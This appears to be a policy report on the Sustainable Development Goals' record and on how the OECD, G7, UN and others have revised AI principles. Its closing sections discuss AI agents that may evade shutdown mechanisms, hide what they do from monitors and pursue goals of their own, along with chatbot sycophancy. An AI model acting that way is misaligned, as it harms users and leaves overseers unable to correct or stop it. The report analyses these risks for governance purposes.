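The estimate for children varies widely because it depends on the baseline. Faster progress saved 18.7 million children compared with the rate of progress from 1990 to 2000, but 9.7 million compared with the rate from 1996 to 2001, when child mortality was already falling more quickly. Up to half of the apparent acceleration may therefore have begun before the MDGs existed.

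Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, tested when trends in development indicators changed. He used an interrupted time series, a method that fits a trend to yearly figures and looks for a point where its slope changes. For each indicator, he used the best-fitting year between 1992 and 2008 as the point of change. The MDGs could not have caused a change in 2000 or earlier. He ran the test on the poorest countries and on a wider group of developing countries, each with and without the few countries that had an outsized influence on the result. For comparison, he also tested some indicators that were not in the MDGs.

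About half of the MDG indicators showed no change in trend, and progress on about a third sped up before 2001. Only one, the burden of debt payments, improved faster from 2001 onwards in all four versions of the test. Progress on child mortality sped up in 2000 or earlier in all four. Nearly all the comparison indicators showed no change in trend, which suggests that something sped up progress on the MDGs' subjects, but that it started in the 1990s. Friedman's explanation is that the goals collected promises from that decade's conferences, when campaigns on many of them were already running.

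The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Friedman examined developing countries as a whole and accepted that the MDGs might have sped up progress in Africa or in countries that relied heavily on aid. McArthur and Rasmussen found their largest gains in such countries. In low-income and African countries, child mortality fell on average more than 2 percentage points a year faster after 2000 than in the 1990s. McArthur had worked on the UN's plan for achieving the goals, so he had a reason to look for success, but he and Rasmussen also reported areas where progress slowed.

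Even the African results cannot be confidently attributed to the MDGs, because so much else changed at the same time. Donors greatly increased their spending on health and set up new institutions to distribute it. The United States began PEPFAR, its large HIV treatment programme, in 2003, during the years when its officials declined to endorse the MDGs by name. McArthur and Rasmussen add that economic growth alone cannot easily explain why child deaths and school completion improved so much faster than access to water. They suggest that health had strong institutions, research and money behind it, whereas it was unclear who was responsible for sanitation or hunger. The MDGs probably strengthened efforts that were already under way, mostly in health, and did little where there were none.

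### What changed inside governments after 2015

Researchers have mostly studied the narrower question of whether governments behave differently because of the SDGs. The largest attempt to answer it is a 2022 review led by Frank Biermann, a political scientist at Utrecht University. For the review, 61 scholars assessed more than 3,000 studies published between 2016 and April 2021. They looked for changes in how people talk about policy, in laws and policies, and in institutions, such as new departments or committees.

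The reviewers found that the goals had mainly changed the language people used. Officials, cities and companies had adopted the language of the goals, and 176 countries had presented voluntary progress reports at the High-level Political Forum. But governments tended to choose the goals that suited policies they already had. Paraguay, for example, adopted its national development plan for 2030 a year before the SDGs and never merged the two. The reviewers found scant evidence that governments had moved money to carry out the goals. The exceptions were governments that had set up coordinating bodies, as in the Netherlands, and campaigners in several countries who used the goals to hold officials to account.

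The studies ended less than six years after the SDGs were adopted, and the pandemic took up part of that time. Laws and budgets change slowly, so the review might have come too early to detect larger effects. Later evidence gives that idea only limited support. UNDP's *Beyond 2030* (2026) reaches almost the same conclusion as the review, that the goals created a shared language and a system of reporting but only limited and uneven reform. It summarises existing research rather than presenting new evidence, so it confirms the review less strongly than it appears to.

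The Forum of July 2026 offered more hopeful signs. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–15 July 2026* (2026), Brazil, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique use the SDGs to guide their national budgets, and Italy and Saudi Arabia use them to coordinate policy between ministries. These are the countries' own accounts, and a ministry can link its budget to the goals by relabelling money it would have spent anyway. Showing that spending had moved would require comparing budgets from before and after 2015.

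The results do not suggest a transformation either. In 2026 the UN had enough data to judge 139 of the 169 targets. According to the United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026), 15 per cent of these (about 21 targets) were on track, 21 per cent showed moderate progress, 32 per cent showed marginal progress and 17 per cent showed none. On the remaining 15 per cent, the world was worse off than in 2015. *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (United Nations, 2026) adds that none of the targets on gender equality was on track.

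By 2024, 134 countries had already met the SDG target for child mortality. But the worldwide rate fell by only 13 per cent between 2015 and 2024, or about 1.5 per cent a year, whereas the MDG target required more than 4 per cent a year. It would be a mistake to blame the SDGs for the slowdown, for the same reason that it is hard to credit the MDGs with the earlier acceleration. War, debt and the pandemic all intervened, and aid from richer countries fell by 6.1 per cent in 2024 and by 23.1 per cent in 2025, the largest yearly fall on record.

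### The targets that expired in 2020

The 2030 Agenda contains no procedure for amending the goals or targets. The General Assembly could change them with a new resolution at any time, but it has never changed a target this way. Only the indicators have a regular review. The SDGs have therefore been more rigid than the MDGs, which gained new targets from the UN within seven years.

The rigidity became awkward in 2020, when 21 of the 169 targets reached their deadlines. About half of these concerned nature and came largely from the Aichi targets, which the parties to the UN's biodiversity convention had set in 2010 for the following decade. According to the convention's own assessment in September 2020, the world had fully met none of the 20 Aichi targets.

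At the first SDG Summit, in September 2019, governments promised to keep acting on the targets with a 2020 deadline, but they did not set new dates. The official list still contains targets that begin "By 2020". Governments made new commitments on the same subjects in other negotiations, which moved at different speeds.

| SDG target for 2020 | What governments agreed elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Halve deaths and injuries from road accidents | In August 2020 the General Assembly proclaimed a new decade of action, with the aim of halving them by 2030 |
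| Conserve at least 10 per cent of coastal and marine areas | In December 2022 the parties to the biodiversity convention agreed to conserve 30 per cent of land and sea by 2030 |
| Ban subsidies that contribute to overfishing | In June 2022 members of the World Trade Organization agreed to ban some of them; the agreement took effect in September 2025 |
| Raise $100 billion a year for climate action in developing countries | Rich countries reached the sum in 2022, by the OECD's count; in November 2024 governments set a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035 |

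The lapse did limited harm in these subjects, because each had a treaty or an organisation where governments could set a new commitment, and some of the new commitments were larger than the old ones. But the SDGs still list the expired dates and don't show what replaced them. Targets without such a forum stayed on the list after their deadlines, and nobody was obliged to renew them.

### The pandemic

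Covid-19 reversed progress on several goals. The share of people in extreme poverty had fallen from nearly 14 per cent in 2015 to roughly 11 per cent in 2019. It jumped in 2020 and began to fall again only in 2022, more slowly than before. Hunger still affected 8.2 per cent of the world's population in 2024, compared with 7.7 per cent in 2015. The number of people falling ill with tuberculosis rose for three years in a row.

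Governments left the targets and their dates unchanged, and reaffirmed the goals at the second SDG Summit in September 2023. *Responding To Cascading Global Crises, SDG Summit Launches New Phase*, a UN press release republished by Scoop, describes the goals as "our global roadmap out of crises". One argument for keeping the targets was that drafters had based them on the results they wanted, and a pandemic does not make it any less desirable that children survive or that people have enough to eat. Lowering the targets would also have excused governments for failures the pandemic did not cause.

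The drawback was that nobody had to say which targets had become unreachable or which should come first. The 2030 Agenda was little help with the pandemic itself. One relevant target calls on countries to strengthen early warning and the management of health risks, but it sets no figure or date. Governments negotiated new rules at the World Health Organization, where they adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025.

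### Artificial intelligence

Neither the targets nor the rest of the 2030 Agenda mentions AI. In the introduction, governments recognised that information technology could speed up human progress, and several targets cover internet access, technical skills and the sharing of technology. The record on these is fairly good, as the share of people using the internet rose from 40 per cent in 2015 to 74 per cent in 2025. But the goals give governments no guidance on what AI systems should be allowed to do.

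No SDG target asks for anything specific to AI, and an indicator has to measure an existing target, so statisticians could not add AI by changing the indicators, as they had done for new technology under the MDGs. Member states dealt with AI in a separate agreement, the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and left the goals as they were.

Writers on the next agenda mostly see this as a gap to fill. Mark Lawrence, a climate scientist, finds it hard to imagine a serious successor that ignores the opportunities and risks of AI (Research Institute for Sustainability, *The Post-2030 Agenda*, 2026). In *Beyond 2030* (2026), Catherine Mbengue and Gabriele Koehler count AI among the changes since 2015 that put the current agenda's relevance in doubt. They mention gains in productivity and access to knowledge but also surveillance, discrimination and monopoly. Neither article settles whether AI needs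 a goal of its own. A separate goal would give AI prominence, but its targets would have to stay sensible for fifteen years, and the technology has changed enormously in far less time.

### The American rejection

On 4 March 2025, when the General Assembly voted on a resolution to create an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence, an American delegate announced that his country "rejects and denounces" the 2030 Agenda and the SDGs. According to the United Nations' record of the meeting, he said that such "globalist endeavours" had "lost at the ballot box". The United States had adopted the goals under Barack Obama, along with every other member state. Global News' *U.S. rejects 2030 UN goals on ending poverty, tackling climate change* describes the renunciation as one of the first by any country, and possibly the first.

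American diplomats repeated the position at the UN's Commission on the Status of Women. In a statement published by iKNOW Politics, they called the goals a programme of "soft global governance" that was incompatible with American sovereignty, and objected to what they called gender and climate ideology in the goals. Some of these objections could have applied to any international agreement, but negotiators had fought over gender and climate in 2014 and 2015.

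The resolution passed by 162 votes to 3, with only Argentina and Israel joining the United States in voting against it. The vote is a poor measure of support for the SDGs because the resolution was about a day of observance and mentioned the goals only incidentally. A better sign of support is that no wave of similar announcements followed.

Because the SDGs are soft law, the United States could leave without notice or penalty, and the goals remained, at least on paper, goals for all countries. Their non-binding status also protected them, because there was no treaty to fail and other governments could carry on without renegotiating anything. American aid cuts and hostility did more damage than the withdrawal itself. The cuts left many organisations in poorer countries in financial crisis, and the hostility now affects the talks on what to do after 2030.

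### What could follow the SDGs

The Pact for the Future provides only for a discussion in September 2027 and does not commit governments to negotiate a successor to the SDGs. Most observers still expect talks to begin at the SDG Summit that month. Koehler and Mbengue write in *Towards a Human rights-Centred, Transformative Agenda Beyond 2030* (2026) that informal discussions have already begun in the EU, the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies.

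**Extending the goals** is the simplest choice. Governments would keep the 2015 text, perhaps with small changes, and move the deadline. In 2024 a group of researchers led by Francesco Fuso Nerini proposed in *Nature* to extend the framework to 2050, with interim targets. *Four future scenarios for the 2030 Agenda* (2026), written by two foresight advisers at GIZ, Germany's development agency, and published in Development and Cooperation, includes an extension among four possible outcomes. An extension would preserve what governments agreed in 2015, which they might not be able to agree again. But it would not by itself address the reasons most targets are behind schedule, and governments would learn that a deadline moves when they miss it.

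**Adapting them** means keeping the existing goals and adding what is missing. Lawrence favours this, arguing that the goals rest on human rights, which do not expire in 2030, and that what counts as sustainable shifts as technology and the climate change. He makes a persuasive case for additions but does not explain how to make them without inviting every government to reopen the clauses it dislikes.

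Replacing the SDGs could mean very different things. Ali Jillani, the campaigner interviewed by CIVICUS, wants a bolder successor, and Mbengue and Koehler want one with stronger accountability for human rights. But the GIZ advisers also see a possible return to a shorter list of basic needs, like the MDGs, or an agenda shaped much more by authoritarian governments. A new agreement could therefore be weaker than the SDGs, even if the people calling for it want a bolder one.

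Few people openly advocate letting the goals lapse, although it would suit the present American position. allAfrica (2024) raised a partial version for Africa, which was on track for only 10 of 144 measurable targets. It suggested that countries there could speed up, ask for more time, or drop some goals and spend the money on their own priorities. The goals could also lapse by accident if the talks collapsed. The GIZ advisers also suggest that rival groups could adopt separate agendas, one led by the EU and another by China.

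### Stronger institutions instead of new goals

In *No Need for New Goals*, a brief published on 1 December 2026, Elsässer, Oo and colleagues argue that governments should not spend the coming years negotiating another list of goals. They think the current goals have lasted well as a shared language but have not been widely implemented, despite wide endorsement. They want governments to build institutions that coordinate policy, track progress better, line up finance with the goals, and bring the goals into decisions from global to local level. They would draw on UN80, the UN's current programme of internal reform, and they think much of the work could begin before 2030.

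The diagnosis fits the evidence. If the goals mostly changed how governments talk, a better list would probably do the same. But the brief is not an independent check on the 2022 review, because Biermann is one of the brief's editors. Pamela Chasek, who reported on the SDG talks, co-wrote the brief.

Stronger institutions would be hard to create because they need the consent of the same governments that insisted on voluntary review in 2015, and several of those governments still hold that position. At the Forum of July 2026, Paraguay's delegate stressed that follow-up and review were voluntary, and Iran's delegate said the entire agenda was. The UN was also short of money, partly because some members had withheld or delayed their contributions. Governments give up little by accepting new goals, which is one reason they keep accepting them, but they would give up more by accepting institutions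 with real powers. Even with stronger institutions, the goals' deadlines would still pass in 2030, so governments would have to agree on at least some new wording.

UNDP's paper also takes no position on whether to extend, revise or replace the goals. It treats the main problem as how to govern deep economic and social change within ecological limits. This is a useful reminder that the list of goals is only part of the problem, but it gives diplomats little idea of what to propose in 2027.

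### Who is likely to want what

Most governments have not yet taken a public position on a new agenda, so much of the available information comes from experts' guesses. The German Institute of Development and Sustainability (IDOS) held a private discussion with some of these experts in April 2026, and IDOS's *A Global Sustainability Framework Until And Beyond 2030* (2026) summarises what they expected. India, Indonesia, South Africa and many small island states would probably support a new agenda, and China would too when the time came. Japan had already begun consulting at home. Many European governments and the European Commission were reluctant to start thinking about the subject. The United States and Russia might work against any agenda, and Argentina might follow the American lead.

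The participants thought that few countries would oppose a successor outright, and that the main dispute would be over how strong it should be. Many of them wanted to spend less effort on the list of goals and more on how governments carry it out, much as Elsässer and colleagues argue in their brief. They also wanted a period of learning from experience before any drafting, as the Open Working Group had. But they doubted there would be consensus to repeat that group's format, and they disagreed about whether to negotiate finance in the same talks. The GIZ advisers are more pessimistic about the United States. They would count it as progress if it merely stayed out of the talks, and they think the 2028 presidential election is unlikely to bring a complete change of policy before 2030.

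Governments voted on disputed passages of the Forum's yearly declaration in 2024, 2025 and 2026. In July 2026 the G77 and China won a vote to remove a reference to moving away from fossil fuels, which the European Union wanted to keep. Russia dissociated itself from the passages on gender equality, while Japan and Britain distanced themselves from the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. Negotiators had settled most of these same disputes with vague wording in 2015. The declaration still passed by acclamation, so the disagreements have not yet stopped governments from adopting a common text.

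There is also less time to agree on what follows the SDGs than it seems. Colombia lobbied for the SDGs for about a year and a half before the agreement at Rio, and it took more than three years after that to reach the summit that adopted them. Talks that began in September 2027 would have a little over three years before the goals expire at the end of 2030. Lawrence thinks the early discussion was too cautious, partly because people feared that talking about 2031 would give governments an excuse to give up on 2030.

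## How have international AI principles been updated so far, and have they kept up with AI?

Of the main international texts on AI principles, only the OECD Recommendation has clearly changed since governments approved it. The OECD revised it in November 2023 and again in May 2024. The G20 and UNESCO texts appear unchanged, while the G7 has updated the questions it asks companies. The UN has set up a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI, but neither writes principles.

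### The OECD's first version

The OECD wrote its Recommendation in a year. In May 2018 a committee of member governments, now called the Digital Policy Committee, agreed to form an expert group. More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned their work into a draft and approved it in March, and the OECD Council adopted it at a ministerial meeting on 22 May 2019.

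Governments took more than three years after Rio to agree on the SDGs. The OECD had an easier job because it involved far fewer governments, most of them rich democracies, and its text had no figures or deadlines. Its members also let experts prepare the first version, which the G77 had refused to do at Rio.

### A new definition in 2023

Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system covered predictions, recommendations and decisions made for "human-defined objectives", so it did not clearly cover a chatbot writing a poem.

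The OECD's Digital Policy Committee approved a new definition of an AI system on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it on 8 November. The new definition added "content" to the list of outputs and covered both implicit and explicit objectives. It also reflected the fact that some systems keep changing after their release. According to an OECD explanatory memorandum, the purpose was to keep the principles relevant and technically sound.

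The OECD says that it saw a "window of opportunity" for the change, without explaining why it arose. The most likely explanation is that the European Union was then negotiating the final text of its AI Act and needed a definition. *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's AI website about the 2024 update, names the EU, the Council of Europe, Japan and the United States as places where laws or regulations were adopting the OECD's definitions. Governments that copy a definition into law have a practical reason to want it right, which may be why this was the fastest revision of any AI principle so far.

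### The five-year review

When the Council adopted the Recommendation, it told the committee to report after five years on whether the text was still relevant. The committee did this through its Working Party on AI Governance, set up in 2022. In its 2024 report, it concluded that the Recommendation remained "fully relevant" but needed updating, above all because of generative AI. The committee was judging its own text, so it is not surprising that it found the text still relevant. Ministers adopted the changes on 3 May 2024.

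| Part of the text | 2019 | November 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives of an AI system | Defined by humans | Explicit or implicit | No change |
| Outputs of an AI system | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | "Content" added | No change |
| Title of the second principle | Human-centred values and fairness | No change | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with fairness and privacy listed under them |
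| False information | No provision | No change | Address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting free expression |
| Stopping a system | No provision | No change | People should be able to override, repair or decommission a harmful system safely |
| Risk management and traceability | Under safety | No change | Under accountability, with more detail |
| Report on relevance | After five years, then regularly | No change | Within five years of the revision, then at least every ten |

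The 2024 revision also covered misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose, and explicitly mentioned environmental sustainability. The new reporting rule is looser than the old one in the long run, because it replaces "regularly" with intervals of up to ten years. The OECD's background note to the Recommendation still describes the old rule.

Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, compared the old and new versions clause by clause. Their list of changes is useful, but they seem to have two of them backwards. They write that the OECD replaced "output" with "outcome", and that plain-language information about a decision is now meant to help people challenge the decision instead of understand it. The current text uses "output" and links plain-language information to understanding.

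Moving a clause from one principle to another can change how national rules are assessed. Digital Policy Alert matches 74 kinds of regulatory requirement in national AI rules to the OECD's principles. After the OECD moved risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, accountability's share of these requirements rose by 8 percentage points to 32 per cent and safety's fell by 7 points, although no country had changed a rule. The World Bank's new poverty line similarly changed the number of people counted as poor.

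### Interpreting the text instead of revising it

The OECD's 2026 edition of the Recommendation lists no revision after May 2024. Since then, companies have begun to sell and use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and operate other software with little supervision. The OECD has so far dealt with agents by explaining how the existing text applies to them.

In February 2026 the OECD published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper by its expert group on the subject. The paper collects the features that people most often include in definitions of AI agents and matches them to the parts of the OECD's definition of an AI system. *What agentic AI is and does*, the OECD's short account of the paper, presents this as a way to make terms more precise and consistent. In September the OECD published *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), which is based on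 interviews with organisations in several regions and sectors about how they use and control agents.

This method is quick and does not invite governments to reopen clauses they dislike. But a working paper does not commit governments to anything, so a government that disagrees with the OECD's reading can ignore it, and campaigners cannot cite it as a promise that ministers made.

The OECD has also built an index, available on its AI website, that assesses countries' progress in carrying out the Recommendation. Governments therefore have a way to measure progress on the AI principles but no agreed target, whereas the SDGs began with many targets that nobody could measure.

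### The G20, UNESCO and G7 texts

The G20 does not seem to have revised its 2019 principles. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), a study of 13 documents from international bodies, notes the OECD's revisions but mentions none for the G20 or UNESCO. This is suggestive but not proof, because the study examined the documents' themes, not their histories. If the G20 text is unchanged, China and Russia have endorsed only the 2019 version, which lacks the later provision on stopping harmful systems.

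UNESCO's member states adopted their Recommendation by consensus a year before ChatGPT came out. Revising it would require agreement among far more countries than belong to the OECD, so UNESCO's governments have good reason to leave the text alone.

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies then chaired by Japan, launched the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. Companies and other organisations can describe how they follow the code by answering a questionnaire that the OECD runs. In May 2026 the G7 updated the questionnaire to include direct questions about AI agents, but the code does not appear to have changed.

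*Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 1 December 2026) examined the first reports, which came from 31 organisations, 26 of which build or use agents. Of those 26, 20 described specific practices for finding the risks of agents, but only eight assessed the whole setup, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. The organisations volunteered and described their own practices, so practices across the industry are probably worse.

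The update got little political attention. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that G7 leaders met at Évian, in France, a few weeks later and did not mention the Hiroshima process in their published texts. The questionnaire can still be useful, and the lack of attention made it easier to change. The G7 added a question about agents within months, while the OECD's Recommendation still does not contain the word.

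### A panel that gives no advice

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the UN AI panel and the Global Dialogue, both of which governments had promised in the Global Digital Compact the year before. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who come from all five UN regions and serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI. UN officials provide staff but do not direct its research or approve its findings.

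The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue. The panel's central warning, on the page presenting the *Preliminary Report*, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The page also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get clear evidence too late. According to Tanner and colleagues, the report puts the doubling time for agents' capacity on software tasks at roughly four to seven months. It also documents links between severe mental health harms and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

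The report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and Ressa said recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence, and the Assembly had in any case asked for reports that were relevant to policy but did not prescribe it. This protects the panel from governments that would reject its science because they disliked its advice. It also means that no UN body has the job of turning the evidence into wording, as the Open Working Group's co-chairs did in the SDG talks.

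The panel can also publish shorter briefs between its yearly reports. A UN press release describes it as a body designed to move with the technology, and its brief on AI agents, released on 21 September 2026, gives some support to that description. The panel had expected to write about the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance tools, but it took up agents after an incident that summer and published within about two months. It issued the brief unedited and promised to post updated versions beside the old ones.

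### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue held its first session on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN member states could take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society. The co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. The United States sent a White House adviser and took little part.

A six-month consultation came first and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The geographical spread was much better than at the morning hearings of the SDG talks, where most speakers came from the most developed countries. It probably helped that people could take part in writing, without travelling to New York.

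Governments were the only group whose submissions ranked capacity-building (developing the skills, computing power and institutions that countries need to use and regulate AI) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. When the panel's report came out, Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, argued for capacity-building. He said the benefits of AI go to places that already have institutions, skills and data, while elsewhere the same technology can displace workers and widen inequality. The two priorities overlap, since a government without experts cannot check whether an AI system is safe, but they compete for money and time on the agenda. The G77's demand for means of implementation caused the same kind of dispute in 2014.

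Governments did not negotiate a text in Geneva. The co-chairs wrote a summary of what they had heard, with four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI promises a great deal for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
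- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Probably no government would object to any of these. Safety, which most groups outside government put first, appears only in the reference to risks and in the point about children. A summary by two ambassadors binds nobody and cannot be voted down or vetoed, so it was a sensible format for a first meeting. It also gave governments no wording to defend or revise.

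Aneja and Gupta praise the consultation because the organisers asked participants how the Dialogue itself should work, but say it is unclear what will happen to the answers. They also argue that the Dialogue has no authority to turn discussion into commitments, and that many of the harms discussed in Geneva were already well documented. Both work for Digital Futures Lab, a research organisation that wants binding obligations on companies, so they could be expected to find a discussion forum too weak, but they are right that the Dialogue lacks this authority.

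### What could change in 2027

Most of the opportunities to revise international AI norms in 2027 are at the UN.

| Date | Event | What governments could change |
|---|---|---|
| By May | The UN AI panel's next yearly report | Nothing directly; it informs the Dialogue |
| May | Second Global Dialogue, New York | The Dialogue's format and whether it continues |
| May | High-level review of the Global Digital Compact | The Compact's promises on AI |
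| September | The High-level Political Forum considers sustainable development beyond 2030 | Whether AI enters the agenda that follows the SDGs |
| During the year | Britain's presidency of the G20 | The G20 principles of 2019 |

In December the EU's delayed rules for high-risk AI are due to start applying, although these are binding law and not principles.

The May meetings matter most because the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, while the panel has a three-year term. If governments do not extend the Dialogue, the panel will go on producing evidence after the Dialogue it was meant to inform has ended. The calendar has no entry for the OECD, whose committee could propose a revision at any time, as it did in 2023, but does not have to report until 2029.

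### How far AI could move during one negotiation

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's older estimate was every seven months.

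The SDG talks give a sense of how long a large negotiation takes. They lasted 39 months, from the Rio conference in June 2012 to the summit in September 2015. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months would double nearly 11 times in that period, growing to about two thousand times its original size.

| Period | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| One year | About 10-fold | About 3-fold |
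| 39 months, from Rio+20 to the adoption of the SDGs | About 1,800-fold | About 48-fold |

These figures illustrate the pace and are not a forecast. The best public models in METR's November update had time horizons of up to 27 hours. Multiplying 27 hours by 1,800 gives a task that would take one person more than twenty years of full-time work, and nobody has a set of such tasks to test a model on. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year but projected that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet, though no such trend can last indefinitely.

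Small errors in the doubling time also produce large errors in the total increase over 39 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. That is reassuring about the trend, but a doubling time 10 per cent longer would reduce the 1,800-fold increase to about 900-fold, and one 10 per cent shorter would raise it to about 4,200-fold. The time horizons themselves were less reliable, because a consistent error in the human completion times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

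A model that can do tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as capable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. He found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

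Even at the slower rate, delegates who began with a year of evidence, as the Open Working Group did, would be drafting from a picture of AI that was out of date by a factor of three or more. The UN AI panel had a smaller version of this problem in 2026. METR's November estimate was already faster than the fast end of the range in the panel's July report, although the two may not measure the same thing.

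### Do the OECD's words still fit?

Members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and campaigners together, argue in the online journal Just Security that general principles can still apply after a great deal of technical change. They write that many international principles, including UNESCO's, already apply to AI agents. They also list risks that agents may add, such as errors that spread from one connected system to another.

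The provision on stopping AI systems, which the OECD added in 2024, is a good test of whether the principles have kept up, because AI agents put it under the most strain. It calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", so that systems that risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The UN AI panel's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, addresses the same problem two years later. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), uses "loss of control" for cases where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own.

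#### Words that still hold

The aim is still sound. Overriding a system is a way of directing or constraining it, and decommissioning it is a way of stopping it, so someone drafting the aim from scratch in late 2026 would probably choose similar verbs. The definition of an AI system also still works. It covers decisions that influence "physical or virtual environments" and systems with different levels of autonomy, which describes agents fairly well.

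The 2023 change to "explicit or implicit objectives" now looks more important than it did then. The panel worries most that agents may pick up goals of their own from the way companies now train them. The 2019 wording, which referred to human-defined objectives, fitted such agents badly.

The OECD also wants AI systems to be safe "throughout their entire lifecycle", which it defines to include testing. A principle that covered only products on sale would not have covered the agents in the incident behind the panel's brief, because they were still under evaluation.

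#### Words that need detail

The weakest phrase in the provision is "mechanisms should be in place", because a company can install an off switch without knowing whether it would work on a system that is trying to avoid it. The panel is unsure whether today's safeguards will still work on agents that can understand them and find ways around them. The Recommendation does not require anyone to test the mechanisms, or to retest them when the system becomes more capable.

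People can act on systems that "exhibit undesired behaviour" only if they notice the behaviour. The panel warns that more capable agents may be harder to monitor and better at hiding what they do. The accountability principle helps, since companies should be able to trace the data, processes and decisions behind a system's outputs. For agents, though, somebody needs to spell out that this includes recording each action and the messages between agents, and having people or other systems check the record while the agent is working.

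"Decommissioned" suggests a single system with a single owner. Switching off an agent does not undo any changes it has already made to files, messages it has sent or processes it has started on other organisations' computers. The panel notes that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders. If only eight of the 26 organisations in Russo and Choi's sample assess the wider arrangement around their agents, most do not yet plan for this.

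"As appropriate" leaves each company or government to judge when a mechanism is necessary. The same words weakened the SDG target on shared rivers, but they do less harm here because a chess program and an agent with access to a bank's systems need different controls. Guidance could keep this flexibility and still specify which kinds of system always need a tested way to stop them.

The Recommendation also makes companies and others accountable "based on their roles" but doesn't specify who is responsible for stopping an agent. It could be the developer, the business that uses the agent, or the owner of a tool the agent is operating. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think this is the main question and that the UN panel's brief neglects it. They argue that the panel treated companies' poor testing and oversight as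 a puzzle about the model and put technical fixes ahead of legal liability, although they acknowledge that it discusses both. Their criticism is a reason to add detail to the accountability principle as well as the safety one. Technical detail is still needed, because a company that is liable for its agents has to know how to stop them.

#### What is missing

The Recommendation does not mention AI incidents. The panel finds that no single organisation or country sees enough of them to identify every emerging pattern, so governments and companies have reason to share reports. The OECD has a common way of classifying incidents and a monitor that collects them from press coverage, but its member governments have not committed in the Recommendation to reporting what they know.

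This gap may partly reflect how the OECD chose what to cover in 2024. According to *Evolving with innovation*, the principles deal with tangible risks such as cyberattacks, misuse and breaches of privacy, and the OECD handles hypothetical scenarios through other means, such as horizon scanning. This keeps the principles practical, but some risks of agents went from hypothetical to tangible within about two years. The provision on stopping systems was ahead of most of the evidence in 2024, and it is now the one people need most.

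Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) argue in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that governments cannot wait for reliable estimates of AI risks. They recommend a guide by researchers supported by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The guide favours reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and keeping the ability to adapt. Most of the detail on testing, monitoring and shutting down agents could go into the practical guidance that the OECD Council has already told its committee to develop and update, but governments themselves would have to promise to report incidents.

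## Which features of the goal-setting process could help keep AI principles current?

The aim of the OECD's provision on stopping AI systems still holds, but the provision lacks much of the detail people now need. Six features of the SDG process could help governments add such detail in time. Most of them already exist for AI in a weaker form.

### A date by which governments must decide

The MDGs' expiry in 2015 forced governments to decide what should follow them. AI principles have no equally strict deadline. The closest is the OECD committee's next report on its Recommendation, due by May 2029.

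A firm end date would help most with texts that governments have little reason to reopen, such as the G20 principles and UNESCO's Recommendation. If a text lapsed unless renewed, governments that wanted to keep it would have to act. Campaigners would also know years ahead when to press for changes.

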